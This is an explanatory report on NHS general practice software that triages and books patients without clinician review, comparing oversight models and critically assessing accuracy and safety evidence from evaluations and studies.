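# Human oversight of AI systems that schedule patients without clinician review

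## How a patient's request becomes an appointment without staff review

In automatic booking, software gives a patient an appointment, or sends the patient to another service, before any member of staff has seen the request. In England's National Health Service (NHS), it has appeared mainly in general practice, where people take most health problems first and where general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) rarely have enough appointments to meet demand. Requests must be sorted by urgency and by the service that should deal with them, a process called triage. Until recently, a receptionist did this on the telephone or a GP did it by reading through a list.

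Practices in England must by contract offer patients an online consultation tool, the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) told Parliament in July. Typically the patient fills in a form, which goes to an inbox that a receptionist or doctor works through. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* gives a target of 24 hours for requests from the NHS App. Automatic booking removes the inbox, and the software takes over more decisions than the word "booking" suggests. Whether this is safe depends on which decisions the software makes, who checks them, and when.

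### One request, step by step

An invented patient, a 46-year-old woman who has had heartburn for three weeks, opens her practice's website on a Sunday evening. Her practice uses GP Triage, a platform from a British company of the same name. The steps that follow are based on the company's 2026 *Service Definition*, which describes the product to NHS buyers.

The software first checks the patient's identity against a national NHS database, a check receptionists used to make by asking for a name and date of birth. This takes little judgement, but choosing what to ask about her symptoms takes more. A questioning module picks each question based on her earlier answers, to find out what is wrong, how long it has gone on and what risk factors she has. For heartburn, a careful questioner would ask about trouble swallowing, weight loss or pain that comes on with effort, since these are red flags,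 symptoms that call for urgent assessment. The receptionist or a GP ringing back used to decide what to ask, and either could also hear whether the caller was short of breath.

GP Triage next rates clinical requests as urgent, semi-urgent or routine, and sends administrative ones, such as requests for sick notes, to the office staff. *Care navigation and triage in general practice* (2023), a guide from the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, describes a practice where a doctor does the rating instead. At Wilmslow Health Centre, the on-call GP marks each request red for an appointment in the same session, amber for one within a week or two, or green for the next routine slot. The patient gets a link to book only after the GP has done this.

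No GP reviews the request from the woman with heartburn. The software rates it as routine and applies the practice's rules to choose her care pathway, which determines, for example, whether she sees a GP or a pharmacist. Receptionists trained as "care navigators" used to make that choice for each patient. In a sense the practice still makes it, but only once, when it sets up the software, for all patients who fit the rule.

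The software then searches the practice's diary for a free slot of the type the practice has matched to the patient's problem and its urgency. If it finds none, it follows a fallback rule, a preset instruction that might put her on the duty clinician's list, ask her to telephone, or send her to a service outside the practice. A receptionist with a full diary could ask a doctor what to do, but the software can only follow the rule, so the quality of the rule matters most on the busiest days.

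Finally, the software writes the appointment into the diary and sends a confirmation with safety-netting advice, which explains what changes should make her seek help sooner and how to do so. On Monday morning, her request and its outcome appear on a dashboard, where staff can review, reassign or escalate it but don't have to. The first clinician to read about her heartburn may be the one who sees her at the appointment.

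### Where the clinical decision sits

The other product that practices buy for automatic booking is Rapid Health's Smart Triage, which covers much the same steps. In *Smart Triage*, its entry in the government's catalogue of cloud services, Rapid Health promises access online, by phone and in person, with routing "without manual handling". The division of control is stricter. According to Rapid Health's *Service Definition*, also from 2026, the company writes and maintains the clinical logic centrally and buyers cannot modify it. Practices can set the routing, which determines the local service, appointment type or pool of slots each result leads to. In the same document, Rapid Health advertises "buyer-configurable clinical pathways", which seems to contradict this unless "pathway" means the route a patient takes after the assessment rather than the questions inside it.

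To switch automation on, a practice maps its existing appointment slots to the software's outcomes by pathway and urgency. Rapid Health's *Better manage patient demand with smarter triage in primary care* explains that some practices create special slots for this purpose, which caps the number of automatic bookings. The patient then makes the final decision by choosing a day and time from the free slots that the mapping allows. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, an NHS programme that backs new products, says that patients are offered an average of 61 slots and typically choose one three to seven days ahead.

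This split helps identify the source of an error. If the questions miss a warning sign, only Rapid Health can correct them. If the questions detect it, but the practice has mapped the urgent result to a clinic with no free appointments until Thursday, the practice's own settings are at fault.

*GP Triage and Infermedica partner to bring certified AI triage* (Bushen, 2026), an article on Infermedica's website, describes how the two companies divide the work. Infermedica, a medical software firm, supplies the module that interviews the patient and recommends a level of urgency. GP Triage supplies the layer that routes requests, books appointments and sends messages. The module weighs how likely various explanations for the patient's symptoms are, while the booking layer applies the practice's settings. GP Triage says that only the module counts as a medical device.

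GP Triage says that the models "do not replace clinical judgment", but also that the platform "automatically decides how urgent the request is and where it should go". These statements are in some tension, and both can be true only if a clinician exercises judgement at some point. For a routine booking that nobody opens on the dashboard, that happens at the appointment, after the patient has already waited as long as the software's urgency decision allowed.

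PATCHS, an online consultation system used in English practices, is an older type of system, in which the software helps and staff decide. Syfrah, a website that reproduces entries from trial registries, carries the plan for a four-year study of PATCHS's AI triage. An entry on the trial registry ISRCTN describes how an add-on of this type works. Requests go straight to the practice, and the add-on picks out urgent and emergency ones as soon as patients submit them. If it misses one, a person will still read the request, but only after it has waited in the queue. According to the same entry, the add-on is needed because urgent patients may be delayed in an unsorted queue, so a fair comparison is between automatic booking and a late human check, not an instant one.

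### Fixed rules and learned models

Software can rate urgency in two different ways. One is to follow fixed rules written by people, such as a rule that sends a patient who reports chest pain and breathlessness to an emergency department. NHS 111, the national phone and online service for urgent care, uses rules of this sort. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the service's algorithms as deterministic, taking callers through a largely linear assessment.

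Developers train a learned model on a large number of past cases, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers. For a new patient, the model usually produces a probability, which the software compares with a threshold. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the model estimates a 3 per cent chance that a heart problem is causing our patient's heartburn, and that the threshold for an urgent rating is 2 per cent. She gets an urgent slot. If she had answered one question differently, the figure might have been 1.8 per cent and she would have waited a week, even though nobody wrote a rule linking that answer to that wait.

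The labels on real products do not correspond exactly to this distinction. A probabilistic system does not have to be a learned one, because doctors can set the probabilities by hand, and Bushen says that more than 155,000 hours of physicians' work went into Infermedica's technology. Rapid Health says that Smart Triage has "AI-enabled components" working within clinician-defined protocols, but does not specify in its service definition which steps those components carry out. iatroX's *Autonomous AI Triage in the NHS*, a commercial blog and not the strongest authority, calls Smart Triage rule-based and says that the same answers always lead to the same routing.

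Repeatability matters after a complaint because an investigator will want to enter the patient's answers again and see whether the result is the same. Fixed rules allow this, and they also let the investigator identify the rule responsible. A learned model can be just as repeatable. If its parameters are fixed and nothing in it is random, identical answers give identical probabilities. GP Triage's term "probabilistic" is therefore compatible with the "deterministic" decision paths in Infermedica's *Conversational Triage*. However, a learned model gives the investigator less explanation for the result than fixed rules do.

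The software's results are not repeatable when its output is partly random, as is common with large language models, or when it keeps learning from patients while in use. Shaw and colleagues say that no continuously learning devices are currently in use in UK healthcare. Software updates are a more likely obstacle. GP Triage applies routine updates without any action by the practice, so anyone examining a June booking in November needs to know which version was running in June. Even perfectly repeatable rules would reproduce only the rating, because the appointment also depended on the practice's settings that week and on which slots were free at that minute. A good log of the software version, settings and free slots would probably help an investigator more than the choice between rules and models.

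### Who checks, and what there is to catch

Review before booking requires a staff member to check the software's proposal before it takes effect, so each request waits until someone is free to look at it. With review by exception, staff check only the requests that the software or a rule sends them, such as those a fallback rule puts on the duty list. With audit after booking, staff check a sample of completed automatic bookings to find out how well the system is doing. A dashboard that shows every request doesn't provide any of these forms of oversight until a practice assigns someone to check it.

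The software under-triages when it rates a request as less urgent than it is. Suppose the woman above gets heartburn when she climbs the stairs and it fades when she sits down, which suggests a heart problem rather than a stomach problem. She does not mention this pattern, none of the software's questions reveal it, and she gets a routine appointment for the following week. The software can also over-triage, or rate a request as too urgent. A man of 24 who strained a chest muscle moving a sofa selects "chest pain", and the software sends him to an emergency department, where he spends the evening and takes up staff time that somebody else needed. Systems may over-triage deliberately. According to Shaw and colleagues, NHS 111 may do this as a precaution when it has little information, which increases demand on other services.

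Review by exception misses the woman's case because her request looks ordinary, so no rule flags it for staff. A doctor reviewing requests before booking might catch it, but only by phoning her to ask what the software did not, since the written summary would look ordinary too. An audit might find the booking some weeks later, which could be too late for her but could show that the questions about heartburn need changing.

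### The NHS App triage tool

Under the largest plan for software triage in England, staff will at first review requests before booking. In July 2026 NHS England announced in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* that an AI triage tool in the NHS App would reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all App users by April 2028. The tool, called "My NHS GP" in the 10-year plan for the NHS, adapts its questions to the patient's replies and can request photographs.

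The tool has had one trial so far, at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients across four sites. NHS England reports 29 per cent fewer people queuing on the phone, but a shorter phone queue could simply mean a longer online one. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool or whether the practice's total workload fell. In *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament in March, health minister Ahmed (2026) said the pilot would extend to three more areas by the end of the 2026/27 financial year.

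Official documents are less exact about the clinician's role. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), drawing on the NHS Transformation Directorate, reports that a clinician reviews the tool's summary before the practice contacts the patient by phone or text. UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients*, from a small news site, reports that clinicians will review all of the tool's advice during the trial and can override it. NHS England's July announcement says only that the tool either directs patients "to the most appropriate service" or gives clinicians information to help them prioritise. The tool could direct patients to a service with no clinician involved.

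The nearest thing to official confirmation is *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*, an NHS England blog post of May 2026 in which Clow and Hope write that AI-assisted triage in the App "will include clinical review". They do not say whether every case will be reviewed, or whether the review will happen before the patient receives an answer. In their illustrative prototype, an imaginary man with a four-week cough answers some questions, gets a referral for tests and a prompt to book them in the App, and is finished in a few minutes. A clinician could hardly have reviewed his case in that time, unless one was waiting for it. If the finished tool worked this way, it would be automatic booking on a national scale.

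### How common automatic booking is

Informed people disagree about whether automatic booking is common. Shaw and colleagues' July 2026 protocol sets out an evaluation of AI triage by the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe. They write that in current AI-enabled triage "final decisions remain subject to human review". They describe fully automated triage as an ambition that policymakers and developers are discussing, and as "not currently widespread" in the NHS.

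*GP Practice saved 30 hours a week, £163,000 a year* (2026), a promotional article by GP Triage, describes a practice of about 14,000 patients in Lichfield where the company's software had been booking patients since October 2025 without a clinician or receptionist first reviewing each request. Management in Practice reported that, in an evaluation by the consultancy Unity Insights, Smart Triage allocated 91 per cent of appointments with no staff or clinical intervention. The NHS Innovation Accelerator calls Smart Triage the only fully autonomous system of its kind in the UK, although GP Triage's account of its own software seems to contradict this.

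If the protocol's general statement means that a person reviews every decision, these accounts contradict it. But it may mean only that a person can review any decision. GP Triage would meet that weaker standard because staff can open any request on the dashboard and overrule the result. So would almost any system that practice staff can view on a screen. The protocol's list of AI tools in use includes Klinik and Patchs AI but neither of the two products sold for automatic booking, so the statement may describe the more familiar kind of tool.

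"Not widespread" is harder to fault, because the suppliers' large figures measure other things. The 91 per cent comes from a single practice and is a share of appointments, not of all patient requests. The NHS Innovation Accelerator's figure of more than one million patients covers everyone able to book through Smart Triage in the NHS App, whether or not they have done so. GP Triage cites 27 million triages, but Bushen gives the same figure for health assessments supported worldwide by Infermedica's platform. Even a count of licensed practices would mislead, because Rapid Health offers booking "where enabled" and lets practices introduce automation at their own pace.

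No national body appears to publish a count of bookings that took effect before anyone had read the request. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* says that little is known about how the NHS is using AI in triage. The evaluation team will survey products and suppliers and interview practice staff about the work involved, and expects to finish by the end of January 2027.

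## What studies show about the safety of automated triage

Most research on automated triage concerns software whose output a member of staff checks before anything happens to the patient. These studies can show how often the software and a doctor disagree, but not what happens to the patients they disagree about when no doctor checks. Shaw and colleagues add that much of the literature comes from hospitals, and that work on patients' first contact with the health service often discusses expected rather than measured benefits.

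One evaluation does concern a practice where the software booked most patients by itself, and promoters of the product still quote it.

### The Groves Medical Centre

The Groves, a family practice in New Malden on the south-western edge of London, introduced Smart Triage in October 2023. Unity Insights evaluated the system there until February 2024, comparing the practice with its earlier performance, and found that 91 per cent of appointments were allocated without staff. Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, one of 15 regional networks that spread new products through the NHS, paid for the evaluation. According to Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times* (2024), waits for pre-bookable appointments fell from 11 days to 3 and calls at peak hours fell by 47 per cent. The practice delivered 8 per cent more appointments per working day without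 hiring anyone, even though its GPs had lengthened appointments from 10 minutes to 15.

Accounts of the change in same-day demand disagree. Building Better Healthcare reports that same-day requests fell from over 62 per cent to 19 per cent. Griffiths (2024), in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*, gives the same two numbers as the share of patients whom the practice triaged and booked into same-day appointments, and compares them with a national average of 44 per cent. *Evaluation of AI-Enhanced Triage in Primary Care* (Suwar, 2024), a set of slides by a trainee GP and clinical AI fellow, reports that same-day requests fell by 32 per cent. Whether the numbers count requests or bookings matters for safety. Fewer requests would mean that patients had changed their minds about what they needed, but fewer bookings could mean that the software gave later appointments to patients who asked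 to be seen that day. Griffiths's version fits the product better. Rapid Health sorts requests into emergency, same day, next day, within five days and routine, so the software can assign a next-day or five-day appointment to a request that a hurried receptionist might have booked for the same day.

The fall from 11 days to 3 covers only pre-booked appointments and excludes same-day ones. A rough overall average can be calculated by assuming that these two types make up all appointments. Before the change, 62 patients in every hundred were seen the same day and 38 waited an average of 11 days, which gives an overall average of 4.2 days. Afterwards, 19 were seen the same day and 81 waited an average of 3 days, which gives an overall average of 2.4 days. On these assumptions, the average wait fell by about 42 per cent, but about 43 patients in every hundred moved from a same-day appointment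 to one about three days away. Many of them presumably didn't need to be seen that day, but if the software was missing urgent problems, the patients it missed would be among those 43.

The press coverage does not report how the patients fared. Neither Building Better Healthcare nor Griffiths and Suwar count the urgent problems that the software rated too low, or mention any emergency admissions, late diagnoses or complaints. Building Better Healthcare nevertheless calls this the first time "a study has proven an autonomous clinical system is safe and effective". Unity Insights may have looked for harm and the journalists may have left out the results, but they would probably have reported a clean safety record.

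The result closest to a clinical outcome is a 70 per cent fall in the number of patients who needed a repeat appointment. Both press accounts attribute this to patients getting the right care first time. That may be right, but GPs also had 50 per cent more time with each patient, and 85 per cent of appointments booked through the new system were face to face, a rise of 60 per cent. Either change could have reduced repeat appointments even if the triage software had no effect. Also, a patient who gave up on the practice and went to an emergency department would not be counted as needing a repeat appointment.

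A five-month evaluation at one practice can show that the arrangement is workable. Over a winter, software allocated nine in ten appointments, the phones became less busy and the practice kept running. But the evaluation can't separate the software's effects from those of other changes made at the same time, including longer appointments and the dedicated staff who, according to Suwar, guided patients through the new system. It also provides little evidence about practices with fewer free slots or different settings. Rare harm could easily fail to occur in five months, and slow harm would not have time to appear. If the software gave a routine slot in January to a man whose cough turned out to be lung cancer, he might not have been diagnosed until the summer, well after the evaluation ended.

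Others who repeated the figures have also left out details. Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App* reports that waits "for an appointment" fell from 11 days to 3, without mentioning that this covers only pre-bookable appointments. It also attributes the independent evaluation to Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, which funded it. The network's chief executive, a GP, praises the product in the same article. Suwar reports that patient satisfaction was 93 per cent before the change and 89 per cent after it, a result the coverage tends to omit. A difference that small could be due to chance, and Suwar does not give the number of patients asked.

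Sutton Coldfield Group Practice also uses Smart Triage for direct booking. The software has processed more than 20,000 medical requests there, and patients booked 82 per cent of the appointments made through it straight after finishing the online assessment, according to Health Tech World's *Practice provides a step-change improvement to patient access with Rapid Health*. Calls by 8am on Mondays dropped from over 200 to an average of 80. A count of errors would have been more useful than the phone figures, because even uncommon errors should have turned up in 20,000 requests.

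Direct booking based on a questionnaire began before either practice adopted it. In 2020 the University of California, San Francisco, gave its primary care patients an online tool that sorted them by their COVID-19 symptoms and let some of them schedule their own visits. Triage for one illness is much easier than triage for any problem a patient might have, which Smart Triage has to handle.

### How often software and GPs agree

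The best British figures on accuracy come from a different product, Visiba Triage, and from practices where clinicians checked its ratings. *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage*, a preprint posted on medRxiv in 2025, covers 649 patients who asked for same-day appointments between January and June 2024. The researchers compared the software's urgency ratings with a GP's on an eight-level scale adapted from the Manchester Triage System, which emergency departments use. The ratings matched in 83.7 per cent of cases. The abstract does not name a funder.

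Some matches happen by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts them:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The study's kappa was 0.69, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. If this is the ordinary, unweighted kappa, the observed agreement of 0.837 implies chance agreement of about 0.47. Chance agreement would be 0.125 if the eight levels were used equally, so most of the ratings must have been in one or two levels. The score therefore depends largely on how the software handled the most common kind of request, and a system could score well but still be poor at identifying the few patients who are seriously ill.

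According to the abstract, the software tended to over-triage when it erred, and GPs did not reclassify as an emergency any patient it had rated non-urgent. Rating an emergency as non-urgent is the worst mistake the software could make, so finding no cases is reassuring, although zero in a sample of at most 649 is compatible with a true rate of around one in 200. The software and the GP disagreed about roughly 106 patients, and smaller mistakes can also cause harm, for example when a patient who is not an emergency but should see a doctor within four hours waits until the following week.

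The abstract also doesn't include whether the GPs saw the software's rating before giving their own. If they did, their ratings were probably closer to it as a result, which would inflate the agreement. The abstract does mention that the software was poorly integrated with patients' medical records. A GP who opens the record can see that a woman with a mild fever is having chemotherapy, but software without access to the record would have this information only if it asked and she answered. The preprint concludes that clinician oversight "remains essential" in complex cases, and its results are evidence for triage with that oversight in place.

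*AI enabled triage at the front door of primary care*, an earlier paper by four doctors (Painter, Leung and colleagues), evaluates Visiba's triage tool in an NHS primary care partnership with four sites and more than 12,000 patients. Visiba publishes the paper on its own website. Patients who would previously have had a same-day appointment answered the tool's questions through a link or with a receptionist on the phone. Clinical staff then used the tool's rating to decide whom each patient should see and when, so they reviewed each case before it was booked.

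Of 336 patients with same-day appointments, the software rated about 27 per cent as needing attention that day, including 10 per cent rated as needing it within an hour. It rated 60 per cent as able to wait between a day and a month, and 13 per cent as suitable for self-care. This resembles the Groves result, in which software also judged that most people in same-day appointments did not need them, but here clinicians checked the ratings. They agreed with the software's non-urgent ratings in 95.82 per cent of cases, leaving 14 disagreements among the 336 patients. In six of the 14, the software had allowed 24 hours and the doctors wanted the patient assessed within four hours.

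Painter and colleagues describe the 336 cases as those the software deemed non-urgent, but 336 is also the total number of patients in the evaluation, and the software rated about 90 of them as urgent. If the 14 disagreements all come from the other 246, the rate is 5.7 per cent rather than 4.2. At The Groves, about 43 in every hundred patients moved from same-day to later appointments. If the 5.7 per cent rate applied to them, a doctor would have wanted to see two or three patients in every hundred sooner. This is only a guess at the order of magnitude, because the products differ and a disagreement does not mean that a patient was harmed. There is no published figure from The Groves to use instead.

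In the Visiba network, a clinician could give those 14 patients earlier appointments. The evaluation does not report what happened to them or to the patients whose later appointments the doctors approved.

Suwar also misreports Visiba's results, presenting the 27 per cent as a reduction in "emergency follow-up needs", against 44 per cent nationally. The 44 per cent is the proportion of all appointments in England that practices book for the same day, and the 27 per cent is a proportion of patients who had already qualified for a same-day appointment. Neither figure measures follow-up. In its slides, Suwar describes the software as rule-based with no machine learning, but Painter and colleagues write that it uses clinicians' feedback "to provide continual learning". If the software changed during the evaluation, the agreement figure averages over several versions, and a practice buying it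 today would get a version that differs from all of them.

These studies treat the doctor's rating as the right answer, but doctors often disagree. *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool*, a study in an emergency eye clinic, had two ophthalmologists rate the urgency of cases. Their kappa was 0.22, lower than the 0.38 between the tool and the consultant. Narrow urgency bands may partly explain the low agreement, according to the study, since an American eye service with three broad bands reported a kappa of 0.91 for its tool. So when Visiba's software and a single GP disagree by one of eight levels, a second GP might well have agreed with the software. A panel of several doctors would be a more reliable standard, and the medRxiv preprint recommends benchmarking against clinicians' consensus.

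### Cases that telephone triage got wrong

Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) avoided some of this difficulty in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* by starting from cases where triage was known to have gone wrong. Swedish healthcare providers must report to a national inspectorate any event that seriously harmed a patient or could have. The team collected 146 reports of faulty telephone triage from 2010 to 2021 and turned 69 of them into short written cases. Seven doctors then played the patients, typing the symptoms from each case into a symptom checker that most Swedish regions offer alongside the national helpline. Ilicki works for Platform24, which supplies the software.

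The checker gave the correct urgency in 91 per cent of 390 trials, and the correct urgency or a higher one in 94 per cent. Shaw and colleagues put the accuracy of such tools at roughly 48 to 90 per cent, so this result is at the top of the range. Nobody reviewed the checker's results, but the doctors were using a test environment, so no patient's care depended on them.

All 25 trials in which the checker under-triaged came from four cases. In two of them, gaps in the medical content kept the software from asking a necessary question, and it under-triaged for five or six of the seven doctors. The other two cases described children with unusual thirst or frequent urination, which can be early signs of diabetes. Swedish national guidelines call for such a child to be assessed within a few hours. The designers had deliberately relaxed this to 24 hours for children without other warning signs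 such as vomiting or weight loss, so the checker gave the lower rating to all seven doctors. The designers may have been right to do this. Either way, these errors differ from those of a tired nurse, who might miss one thirsty child and catch the next, because a gap in the rules affects nearly every patient it applies to. Without review, the gap remains until somebody notices several similar cases, which may be spread over many practices.

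The failures cluster by case, so the 390 trials provide less evidence than 390 independent trials would. The paper treats every trial as independent and gives an uncertainty range of 91 to 96 per cent for the safety figure. Counting each of the 64 cases that remained in the analysis once gives a similar percentage but a wider range, roughly 85 to 98 per cent.

Several features of the test favoured the software. Its rules derive from the same national guidelines that three of the paper's authors used to determine the correct answer for each case. Ilicki and colleagues left out extremely atypical cases and discarded 58 trials in which a doctor had entered symptoms that were not in the case or omitted ones that were. They point out that the checker's advice in those trials was appropriate for what the doctors had typed, and excluding them is fair in a test of the rules. But patients describing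 their own symptoms will surely make more such errors than doctors working from a written description, and in automatic booking the appointment depends on what the patient types.

Another five cases were excluded because they were too vague. One was a 26-year-old woman with a cough and a heavy feeling in her chest. The urgency of her case depended entirely on how breathless she said she was. Practices often get requests like hers.

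The software correctly handled 91 per cent of trials based on calls that the helpline got wrong. This does not show that the software is better, because choosing only those calls gave the telephone staff a score of zero. The staff would look just as superior in a set of cases that the software had got wrong. About three-quarters of the cases in the inspectorate's reports also needed immediate attention, so they provide little evidence of how the software handles routine GP complaints such as sore knees and repeat rashes.

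Ilicki and colleagues count a result as safe if it is correct or too urgent, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would score 100 per cent. *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients*, an observational study, compared the Ada symptom app with a triage nurse's rating of 378 people in emergency departments. The app matched the nurse or was more cautious, and so was safe by this measure, in 91 per cent of cases, but it under-triaged 34 people. Agreement with the nurse was hardly better than chance (kappa 0.03), because the app advised 56 per cent of the patients to seek emergency treatment while the nurse rated only 20 per cent as urgent. In an automatic booking system, that much over-triage would fill the same-day slots by mid-morning, and the next patient with a real emergency would be handled by a fallback rule.

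### Larger studies without results so far

The biggest British study concerns PATCHS, whose software flags urgent requests and leaves the booking to staff. ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024) describes a 12-month comparison of at least 20 practices using the flags with 20 continuing without them. The University of Manchester runs the study, and the National Institute for Health and Care Research, a government body, funds it. Researchers allocate practices partly at random and partly by matching them on features such as size and deprivation. The main outcome is the proportion of urgent and emergency requests that practices deal with late.

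This design is far stronger than a before-and-after comparison at one practice, but control practices can have the flags if they ask for them, which would blur the difference between the groups. Practice staff also define which requests count as urgent, so the main figure would leave out any urgent request that both the software and the staff overlook. The researchers expect at least 2,928 urgent and emergency requests, or about 73 per practice over the year. The study was due to finish in April 2026. The registry entry, dated November 2024, contains no results.

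PATCHS gives patients one kind of advice without review. When the software detects an emergency, it immediately tells the patient what to do, which may mean going to an emergency department. A false alarm can send someone to hospital needlessly. Because staff read the queue, the study can't show how dangerous a missed emergency would be without them.

The *AI Triage Accuracy Protocol* (2025), from a companion project on accuracy, presents faster, round-the-clock sorting as a possible remedy for the rush of online requests. According to the register entry, *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care*, the team will use past requests to build four kinds of model, from simple logistic regression to a large language model, and check how each performs for different groups, such as patients of different ethnicities. They will then run the best models in the background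 on new requests while the practice carries on as usual, so they can count the software's mistakes without those mistakes harming patients. No supplier of automatic booking appears to have published a background test done before its product went live.

The University of Oxford is studying what it calls intelligent triage in Surrey and Sussex. Software summarises the patient's request and uses the medical record to score how complex the patient's health is. A clinician reads both and triages the patient in less than three minutes. The university plans to measure waits for urgent care, continuity of care and value for money. The findings will apply to triage by a clinician with software support, not to triage without a clinician. They may, however, show how much clinician review before booking costs. If three minutes per request is affordable, there is less reason to schedule patients without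 that review.

### Compared with a receptionist

Supporters of automatic booking can object that these studies hold software to a standard that no practice meets. At many practices the alternative is a receptionist with no clinical training who gives out appointments in the order callers get through. *Preparing the NHS for the AI Era*, from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, makes the broader point that GPs, the 111 phone line and the 999 emergency line each handle the same problem differently, and patients get mixed messages. If software misses five urgent cases in a thousand and receptionists miss ten, it would be a mistake to refuse the software because it misses five.

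The logic is sound, but nobody has the data needed to apply it. Shaw and colleagues write that how automated triage compares with triage by people "merits further research". The evaluations of Smart Triage and Visiba do not report how often receptionists misjudged urgency before the systems were introduced.

The harm an error does matters as much as how often errors occur. According to Griffiths, 62 per cent of patients whom The Groves triaged before Smart Triage got a same-day appointment. That was wasteful, but it meant that a patient whose urgency a receptionist had completely misjudged would often still see a clinician within hours. With 19 per cent in same-day slots, the same misjudgement more often delays care by days. Software that makes somewhat fewer errors than receptionists could therefore still do more harm. But the old arrangement also harmed people who never got through at eight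 o'clock, and a comparison that counts only booked patients would miss them and make receptionists' triage look safer than it was.

Comparing the software with receptionists is also inappropriate for some practices. At Wilmslow Health Centre, for example, an on-call GP already reads every request, so automatic booking would replace a doctor's judgement. Where practices do rely on receptionists, the comparison can help them decide whether to buy the software, but not whether a person should check its decisions. That requires comparing the software alone with the same software plus a human check.

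Some invented figures show why the two questions can have different answers. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, receptionists under-triage 60 and the software under-triages 50, with 30 patients in both groups. The software makes ten fewer errors, but while it avoids 30 of the receptionists' errors, they would avoid 20 of its errors. If staff who reviewed the software's proposals caught all 20, only 30 errors would remain, half as many as receptionists make alone. In practice, reviewers would catch fewer, since people who check mostly correct proposals tend to start approving them without careful review. Review also causes delays, which have their own risks. A study could measure how many errors reviewers would catch.

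A study comparing receptionists with the software would need consecutive requests from several practices, including those made by phone and those from patients who gave up partway through the form. Receptionists and the software would rate each request without seeing the other's answer, with the software running in the background as in the PATCHS accuracy project. A panel of GPs would then judge the requests where the two differed, without knowing who gave which rating. The panel would also judge a random sample of the requests where they agreed, because the study would otherwise miss errors that both made. The researchers would report under-triage separately for the most urgent patients and link requests to later hospital visits.

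That would show who sorts better on paper. To find out whether patients come to harm, researchers would then have to randomly assign practices either to book automatically or to have staff review each proposal first, and follow the patients long enough to catch a late diagnosis. The PATCHS study shows that English practices will take part in a study of this size. However, it compares flags with no flags, and staff make the booking in both groups.

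## Choosing which requests may be booked without review

Until someone runs that trial, each practice has to decide which requests its software may book alone. *Thinking Differently About Same Day Access*, an interview study of primary care staff in England and Denmark, describes one practice in each country that let patients pick their own slots from an online diary, with no sorting, and later gave it up. A receptionist at the English practice complained that patients "would book anything and everything".

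Automatic booking reintroduces a step that sorts requests, and the practice chooses how far to rely on it. With GP Triage, the practice makes this choice for each pathway in a catalogue. Each pathway has a recommended outcome, such as automatic booking, diversion to another service or the duty list, and a busy practice may simply accept the recommendations. Smart Triage leaves the practice less to decide, because Rapid Health controls the clinical logic and the practice's own rules can act only on the results of that logic. If those results don't distinguish pregnant patients from others, a practice that wants staff to see every request from a pregnant patient would have to ask those patients to phone.

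### Staff time, delay and errors

At a large practice that receives 300 requests a day, a clinician who needs two minutes to read each one would take 10 hours to review them all before booking, which is more than one person's working day. Under review by exception, software that hands 9 per cent of requests to staff would leave them 27 to read, which would take 54 minutes.

Going by the figures in Management in Practice, the software at The Groves allocated all but 9 per cent of appointments by itself. The same share of 300 requests would be 27, and these will probably be the awkward ones. At six minutes each, reviewing them would take 2 hours 42 minutes, still only about a quarter of the time for full review. Auditing one in 20 of the other 273 bookings would add about half an hour.

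Review before booking also makes every patient wait until someone has read their request. If 100 requests arrive overnight and one clinician starts on them at eight, she reaches the last at 11.20. An audit delays no one, and review by exception delays only the patients whose requests go to staff.

Reviewing every request delays bookings, but it lets the reviewer stop any error that is evident from what the patient wrote. Review by exception misses an urgent problem that the software classifies as routine, as with the woman's heartburn. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this an omission error, in which the clinician does nothing because no prompt appeared. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice. An audit comes too late to stop a booking, but sometimes early enough to help the patient. Someone who reads Monday's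 bookings on Tuesday can bring forward an appointment set for the following week.

At an estimated two minutes per review, review by exception and a small audit together take less than an hour and a half a day. Whether full review is worth ten hours a day depends on how many errors the reviewers stop.

### Delayed review in the g-AMIE study

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested what a doctor adds by reviewing a consultation afterwards. The system, g-AMIE, is a restricted version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE. It takes the patient's history by text, during which it must not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. It then writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient that contains a diagnosis and a recommended treatment. A physician can edit the note and message before sending the message, or can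 ask for a follow-up consultation instead. The patient gets no advice until the physician has acted, so this resembles review before booking.

Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. They went through each case once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same restrictions. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had done the interview, and another group of physicians graded the results.

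g-AMIE's main benefit was saving physicians time. Reviewing one of its cases took about 40 per cent less time than a full text consultation, although the consultation time comes from an earlier study of AMIE. Physicians could also review cases at any time and did not need to be present while the patient answered questions. g-AMIE covered 64 per cent of the red flags that examiners had listed for the cases, more than either group of clinicians did. The reviewers accepted 93 per cent of its messages, with or without edits.

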